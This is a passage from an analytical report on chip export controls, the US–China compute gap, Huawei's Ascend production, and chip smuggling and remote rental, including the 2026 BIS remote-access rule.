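China retaliated on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers soon ran short of parts that cost a few cents each, and Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. In late October Nexperia's head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the Chinese unit had not paid. China began allowing exports again after Trump and Xi agreed a wider trade truce, in which the United States also suspended its ownership rule. Karremans suspended his order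 on 19 November, but the court's measures remained in force.

The company has since split in practice. The Chinese unit looked for other wafer suppliers, and its chief said in Shanghai in August 2026 that it had gone from the cutoff to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months, according to Zhang Jie (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state newspaper China Daily. The chief has an interest in making this claim, but the head office's own lawsuit broadly supports it. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for building a rival supply chain in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and other defendants.

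In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials are now looking for investors in Nexperia.

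The Dutch kept control of Nexperia's head office and European factories, and Wingtech lost control of a business it had paid billions for. But because of the intervention, Nexperia lost the plant that finished most of its products, and a subsidiary became a competitor. Beijing showed that it can choose where to retaliate, and it hit carmakers in several countries that had no part in the dispute. The case does not show that China could do to ASML what it did to Nexperia, because it would find an EUV machine much harder to replace than a wafer of transistors.

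### Japan's equipment and materials

Japan's export controls took effect earlier in 2023 than the Netherlands' and covered more kinds of equipment. From 23 July, Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking tools, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin films, etching and lithography. The rules make exports easier to 42 friendly countries and territories, but not to China. They name no target country, which allowed Japan to follow the United States without openly singling out China. Japanese companies could still sell large amounts of less advanced equipment, and China accounted for more than 40% of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, in the year to March 2024. The MATCH Act would put Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon under the same pressure as ASML.

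Japan's position in materials is at least as strong. Its companies make roughly half of the world's silicon wafers and about 90% of its photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints its pattern. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, supplies nearly all the machines that apply and develop photoresist for EUV lithography. ASML's machines, and the American-designed chips that TSMC makes with them, therefore depend on Japanese products.

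Japan has already tried to use such materials as leverage against South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a type of polyimide. South Korean chipmakers kept running, and their government funded domestic substitutes. By 2022 South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a cleaning and etching chemical that was the easiest of the three to copy, had fallen by more than 80% from their 2018 level. South Korea still bought most of its photoresist from Japan, because purity requirements and long testing made customers reluctant to switch. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 without having won the forced labour dispute.

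China can now put pressure on the same industry. In January 2026, during a dispute over Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films. Japan also needs American chips. The computing cluster planned for Noetra, a Japanese AI project, will use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings.

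### Taiwan and TSMC

TSMC takes about 70% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking and makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. Many people in Taiwan see this as protection, which the journalist Craig Addison called a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. According to this view, China would damage its own economy by attacking the island, because Chinese manufacturers rely on Taiwanese chips, and the United States would have a stronger reason to defend Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion and reduce China's output by almost 17% in the first year.

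Sceptics reply that China's claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips, because Beijing has made the claim since 1949 and TSMC was founded only in 1987. A government willing to accept sanctions and heavy casualties might accept a chip shortage too. The absence of an attack does not show that TSMC prevented one, since China did not invade in the decades before TSMC existed either.

American controls have also weakened the argument that fear of losing Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but it now has less to lose than America does when it comes to the most advanced ones. China would gain little by capturing the factories, because they need foreign spare parts, software and engineers, and ASML can reportedly disable their EUV machines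 remotely. But it could set the United States back by putting the factories out of action. TSMC's value as a deterrent therefore depends partly on whether Chinese leaders would care more about their own losses or about the gap with America.

The United States wants to depend less on Taiwan. Trump threatened tariffs on imported chips, and in March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. That September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States make half the chips it needs at home and Taiwan supply the other half. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would not agree.

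In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan reached a deal that set the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. Companies that build chip factories in America can import a quota of chips free of the separate semiconductor tariffs, equal to 2.5 times a plant's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its capacity after completion. The deal gives Taiwan access to its main market for AI chips, but how much access depends on how much production it moves to America.

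Taiwan has kept some control over which chipmaking technology TSMC can move abroad. Under a policy known as N-1, TSMC's foreign plants must use processes at least one generation behind the newest in Taiwan. In late 2025 officials described a stricter version, N-2, with a gap of two generations. How strict these limits are depends largely on whether officials count from processes in production or those still in development. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in Taiwan at the end of 2025, when its Arizona plant was making 4-nanometre chips. It expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and finer chips to be in Arizona eventually. Lutnick said he wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain in the United States. Cheng said this was impossible because an industry built up over decades could not simply be relocated.

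Taiwan is bolder with weaker countries. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had told it to move its representative office out of Pretoria, but suspended them two days later. It cannot act as freely toward the United States, its main arms supplier and the only country likely to fight for it. The US foreign direct product rule also applies to TSMC's chips.

### South Korea's memory and its factories in China

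SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, and SK Hynix alone made more than half. In December 2024 the United States used the foreign direct product rule to control HBM sales to China, including sales by foreign companies, as Euronews (2024) reported. It also exempted the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, from the new equipment rules.

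South Korea is exposed because its companies built large factories in China before the controls. Samsung makes around 40% of its NAND flash, the memory that stores data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its ordinary working memory in Wuxi and has a NAND plant in Dalian. None of these plants makes HBM, but all need American equipment and spare parts. Washington can use that dependence to put pressure on the two companies, which also supply HBM.

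In October 2022 BIS gave the plants a one-year exemption from its equipment controls. A year later it made them "validated end-users", which could receive approved equipment indefinitely without separate licences. It withdrew that status in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, and said it would license the plants to keep operating but not to expand or upgrade. After lobbying from Seoul, it approved shipments for 2026 under an annual licence. The companies avoided a shutdown, but they now need American consent every year, and their Chinese plants will slowly fall behind.

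The MATCH Act treats South Korea better than the Netherlands. It exempts existing factories in China from its countrywide controls if they remain foreign-owned. It also restricts all tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that link the layers of an HBM stack, and names the Chinese memory maker CXMT as a company that should not receive American technology. Samsung and SK Hynix would keep their plants, while CXMT, a future competitor, would have more trouble making HBM.

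South Korea has not publicly threatened to withhold HBM from American companies. Such a threat would be weak because Nvidia is SK Hynix's most important customer, and Micron, the American supplier, would gain sales from any shortage. Seoul has used its position to avoid worse treatment than its neighbours. In a November 2025 deal, the United States promised South Korea chip tariffs no less favourable than those it might offer a country whose chip trade is at least as large as South Korea's, which in practice means Taiwan. The deal also included $350 billion of Korean investment.

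### What the four could refuse

| State | Main American lever | What it conceded | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | American parts in ASML's machines | EUV and advanced DUV sales to China | Its own licensing and, so far, servicing in China |
| Japan | American technology and military protection | Sales of 23 types of equipment without a licence | Its own control list and sales of less advanced tools |
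| Taiwan | Tariffs, American tools and military protection | Advanced AI chips for China and investment in the United States | Its newest processes and most production |
| South Korea | Permits for factories in China, tariffs and military protection | HBM sales to China and upgrades to those factories | The factories' existing production |

The four governments may have made these concessions willingly. Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reported that in January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, called his country and the United States "aligned" on China. A Dutch government that shared American fears about EUV had no reason to refuse. Issues on which a supplier's interests clearly differed from Washington's are better evidence of how it responds to pressure. The Netherlands has resisted American demands on servicing for more than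 two years, and Taiwan rejected an even split of production. Both were able to slow or narrow an American demand, but neither made Washington abandon it.

The United States also has reasons to limit its pressure on these suppliers. Brookings notes that American technology companies cannot do without lithography machines, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, but advises against using these supplies as leverage, since that would invite confrontation. This dependence limits what Washington can do even if nobody makes a threat. Cutting ASML off from its San Diego light source would stop production of the machines that TSMC needs to make Nvidia's chips. Banning only ASML's sales to China would do the United States far less harm, and Congress has chosen that kind of measure.

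The United States would find it harder to overrule the Netherlands and Japan together than separately. If the MATCH Act becomes law, both countries will have the same 150 days to decide whether to match the American controls. If Japan complied first, Washington would need to apply its own controls only to Dutch machines. If both refused, Washington would have to claim authority over the main equipment makers of two allies while relying on those companies to supply American chip factories.

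## China's effort to replace foreign chips

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a foundry in Shanghai, to make new ones. SMIC has no EUV machines, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will still produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will produce four times as many chips, each with almost seven times the computing power on average, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. SMIC's manufacturing process limits how powerful each Ascend can be, and a shortage of memory limits how many Huawei can make.

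### Making AI chips without EUV machines

DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which cannot print lines closer together than about 76 nanometres in a single exposure. The finest wiring on a "7-nanometre" chip (the name of a generation of processes, no longer a measurement) has lines about 40 nanometres apart. A foundry without EUV can split such a pattern between two masks, each with every second line, and print the second set in the gaps left by the first. Finer patterns can take four passes. Each extra pass adds coating, etching and cleaning, so the factory finishes fewer wafers a day, and an error of a few nanometres in lining up the passes can ruin a chip.

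SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase its density by only about 20%. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines until after 2030.

The larger a die is, the more likely it is to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is roughly

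yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. Those chips measure 137 square millimetres, so D would be 0.26, and at that rate only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres, which would have a yield of 18%. For the Ascend 950, its successor, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres, which raises the yield to 35%. That is close to the one widely quoted report on actual production, in the Financial Times in February 2025, which put Huawei's yield on AI chips at nearly 40%.

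The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that TSMC had made most of the dies in Huawei's 910C, which is why Huawei could use large ones. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. Performance fell when Huawei moved to SMIC and smaller dies. The 950's total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C and 15,832 for Nvidia's 2022 H100.

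SMIC probably has enough capacity for the chips Huawei can complete. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35%, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would take about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month. Public estimates put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at tens of thousands of wafers a month, though phone chips and other companies' AI processors also need some of it. Even at half that yield, the 950 would need only about 7,200 wafers a month.

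### The memory shortage

China has only begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks from abroad before US controls on HBM took effect around the start of 2025. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
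|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory slower than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips do not use HBM. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops, which the Chinese company CXMT already made in large quantities. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, when a model reads the user's prompt. A chip can process all the words of a prompt together, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory, and slow memory matters less. Writing the answer depends much more on memory speed, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles that stage.

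Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But the computing power that Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory would rise over the same period from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times, so Huawei's output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

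Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in a standard Nvidia rack. A system with 8,192 chips is due at the end of 2026. All the chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. In Huawei's largest system, distant chips share links that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on software that places related work on nearby chips.

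Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack denser circuits in 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster timetable for its chips in September, but they still think the company is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

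### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Published estimates for 2026 range from about 1% to 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power, using assumptions it considered generous to Huawei. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. That estimate is equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 Blackwell chips, or 1% to 2% of American output.

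The figures differ partly because analysts compare Huawei's output with different totals. American output includes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so Huawei's output is a smaller percentage of it than of Nvidia's alone.

The choice of unit affects the estimate at least as much. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is 880,000 H100 equivalents, based mainly on 8-bit arithmetic. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100s by that measure, so the total is about 350,000 B300s, more than twice the Institute for Progress's upper figure. In 4-bit arithmetic, where a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950, the same chips equal only about 180,000 B300s.

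Analysts have to guess how much memory reaches Huawei illegally. Epoch AI estimated the amount from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls its estimate highly speculative.

### The Horinger estimate

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around each building to estimate how much heat its servers could give off, and so how much power they could use. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had too little cooling for AI servers. Four other buildings had enough cooling for a combined 286 megawatts, and blurred fans and water vapour in the images suggested that three of them were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) assumes that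 servers fill about 76% of the racks, which gives 170 megawatts for those three.

Cottier and Bye then assumed that each building contained the chips Huawei was selling four months before the building opened. They estimated that Horinger has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal about 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

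The result also depends on the choice of site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100 equivalents, or about 11% of Colossus 2. Comparing the largest sites shows where a company could most easily train one very large model, and by that standard China is about two years behind. The world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the record has since doubled every seven months.

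The overall gap in computing power between the United States and China is smaller than the 14 to 1 gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate from customs records. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Both ratios are far below the 25 to 1 ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's production, because China also has many American chips, some bought legally and some smuggled. The number of smuggled chips is the least certain part of the Chinese total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, that would be roughly a million H100s, well above Epoch AI's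 median estimate of 660,000 at the end of 2025.

### Who uses Chinese chips

DeepSeek's use of Huawei's Ascend chips is the best evidence that they can replace Nvidia chips for some work. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. In September, TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how fast Huawei can produce them. That number is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

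DeepSeek has no current plans to train models on those chips. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI describes Chinese chip software in general as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training for several more years.

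The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that was technically plausible. 50,000 chips would be enough, since DeepSeek trained V3, with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. It would be harder to keep that many less reliable chips working together for weeks.

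Some purchases of Chinese chips reflect government policy more than the chips' quality. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from data centres with state funding and told projects less than 30% complete to remove any they had installed. That month, the Financial Times reported that local governments, including Inner Mongolia's, were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Cheaper power makes up for a weakness of the Ascend, which uses more electricity than an Nvidia chip for the same work.

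Chinese companies have also been stockpiling foreign equipment. ASML's sales to China, for example, jumped before the Dutch controls. Chinese companies are now buying tools for hybrid bonding, which LogicFolding requires. Hybrid bonding joins stacked dies directly through their copper contacts, and US controls do not cover most of the tools for it. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these tools, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. China still depends on foreign suppliers for such equipment, though the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

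### How far Chinese models trail

The best Chinese open-weight models are roughly three to nine months behind the best American models, depending on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

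Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work. Wang estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to nine months behind, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end.

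Even a lag of nine months is short for a country with a seventh or a ninth of the compute. Chinese developers can save compute by using methods that others have already shown to work, and some train their models on answers from American ones, a practice called distillation. These comparisons also exclude stronger models that American companies have not released.

So far, Chinese models' lag does not seem to be growing. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. If controls were steadily holding back Chinese models, the lag should grow. But three releases are a small sample, and the widening gap in chips may take years to affect models because developers still use the Nvidia chips they already have.

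### Would China have done it anyway?

China was trying to replace foreign chips, and had made some progress, before the first US limits on AI chips. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and a 2015 industrial plan aimed for the country to supply 70% of its own core components by 2025. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. By the summer of 2022, months before the US limits, analysts had found a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC on the market. However, the United States had already blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so these events do not show what China would have done without American pressure.

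US controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the controls with faster Chinese chip production and more efficient models. The timing is consistent with this, but demand for AI chips surged everywhere in those years and would have encouraged Chinese chipmakers anyway. The effect on software, which Huang warned about, is easier to trace. Large customers find faults in Huawei's software that the company can then fix, which is how Nvidia improved CUDA.

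Chip controls create demand for Huawei's chips, but controls on equipment and memory make it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. The second effect is currently stronger. Huawei is short of memory, and even DeepSeek's order depends on Huawei's production schedule, so H200 sales to China in 2026 probably take few orders from Huawei. For now, that supports the American opponents of chip sales. By 2028 Huawei should have much more HBM, and imports could then take more orders from it.

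Chinese companies invest much less than American ones, so export controls explain only part of the compute gap. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four American companies plans to spend roughly nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

Chip prices give a rough idea of how much the controls widen the compute gap. At an assumed $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, a dollar spent on the Nvidia chip buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic. If Chinese companies now bought only Ascends, free access to Nvidia chips would shrink a nine-to-one gap in new compute to a little under three to one on the same budget. Many of the chips China buys are already American, so the real gain would be smaller unless companies also spent more once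 they could get better chips. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a case in which China bought three million H200s in one year. At $30,000 each, they would cost $90 billion, about five times Alibaba's average annual budget, so money would also limit such purchases.

### Training, serving users and experiments

China's shortage of computing power affects AI training less than the size of the shortage suggests. Training a model requires many chips in one place for a few months, and the leading Chinese companies can still assemble enough, partly by renting American chips abroad. Their main difficulty is that Huawei's Ascend chips are still poor at training.

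Huawei's Ascend chips are most competitive at serving users. Huawei can now offer better hardware than Nvidia's H20, which Beijing discouraged companies from buying in 2025. Its 950DT has the same memory bandwidth as the H20 and more than three times the TPP. At the assumed prices, it also provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But serving many users takes large numbers of chips, and Huawei cannot yet make enough of them.

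The shortage of compute may affect experiments most, and this effect is the hardest to measure. Developers test many ideas on a small scale before they train a full model, and a company with spare compute can test more of them at once. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese AI leaders were already playing down hopes of overtaking the United States in January 2026. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that month that his team used most of its compute to meet customers' demand, while American companies devoted huge amounts to research on the next generation. Parrack expects this disadvantage to grow as AI systems do more of the research, because extra compute will then also provide extra researchers. Little of this disadvantage would show up in benchmark lags as long as Chinese developers can copy the results of American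 experiments.

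## Chinese use of American chips outside China

Restricting chip exports to China does not stop Chinese companies from renting time on the same chips in other countries. It also does not reliably stop diversion, in which a middleman buys chips for use in one country and then moves them to China without a licence. Diversion breaks US export law, but rental was mostly legal until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for chips that serve large Chinese customers remotely.

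### Renting chips abroad

US export controls cover goods, software and technology. BIS concluded in 2009 that they did not apply to computing power provided over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Shanghai that could not have imported them. A non-Chinese company had to own and manage the chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

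Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models largely on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators are also expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

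Nobody publishes figures for how much compute Chinese companies rent. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of all the compute available to them, including Western cloud services. One analyst added up chip supplies and got 2.7 million H100 equivalents. Another estimated how much compute China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. They did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

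About 1 million of the 2.7 million was rented, according to a ChinaTalk figure cited in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post. The post's own range is 670,000 to 9 million. The upper figure is roughly all the compute for rent anywhere at the end of 2025, so it is a ceiling, not a plausible estimate. The lower figure is about the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, so rental probably gives Chinese companies at least as much compute as smuggling does.

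BIS could have restricted rental earlier by attaching conditions to its chip export licences. Tan suggests that it made little use of that power because rental has advantages for the United States that smuggled chips lack. Rental earns money for American companies, and the United States can threaten to end it. It may also let American intelligence agencies see Chinese AI work, because US law allows them to collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers.

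### Estimates of diversion

Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) scales this number up to account for undetected smuggling. The total would be about 375,000 if investigators and journalists had found 80% of the trade, and 3 million if they had found 10%, before any deduction for false allegations. Epoch AI considers both detection rates possible, which is the main reason its range of estimates is so wide.

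Epoch AI also made an estimate from the Chinese side of the trade, using the number of resellers and how much each sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and combining them gave the overall median of 660,000. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year, 169,000, is close, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI based its reseller model on CNAS's.

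Trade statistics provide a separate check on the median estimate. According to Epoch AI, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The largest case in Epoch AI's database implies a price of about $18,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents, a little over a quarter of the median estimate.

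Nanos and colleagues found a much bigger mismatch with Taiwan. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues argue that many of the machines must contain AI chips because those from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. These prices support their claim that the trade is large, but cannot establish how many restricted chips were involved.

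### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rents chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US authorities are investigating whether it also sent chips to China. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 make up more than a third of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's database. They could have been in storage or awaiting installation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

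The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In a joint statement in November 2026, the two departments still referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with China.

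Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 because of scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, but the board reinstated him within two weeks. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he testified that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek. Nvidia and its critics now agree that smuggling happens but still disagree about how much of it Nvidia should have noticed.

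### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to deal with both rental and diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 15 January 2025 and would have required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere, with exceptions that depended on a country's tier.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Buyers there could import chips without a fixed limit. For some transactions, they had to promise not to send the chips outside the group or give outsiders access to them through the cloud, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra. Once a buyer's chips exceeded a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 253 million, equal to about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive that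 promise before the first shipment.

Most other countries, around 120, were in the middle tier. Each could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million from 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, companies that met strict security standards could apply for separate allocations, which would not count against the national limit. Existing restrictions continued for the bottom tier, which included China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models.

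Allies objected to their places in the tiers. The middle tier included Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland and Portugal, although these EU members share a single market with Germany and France. The national limit was also low for a country with serious AI ambitions, since the world's largest AI data centre alone had exceeded it by August 2024. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft argued that limits on friendly countries would drive customers to Chinese suppliers.

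On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure whether some of its provisions still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, in the same document that introduced the new limits on rental.

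### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it. It makes a licence for the chips depend on whom the data centre will serve, but does not treat renting remote access to them as an export in itself.

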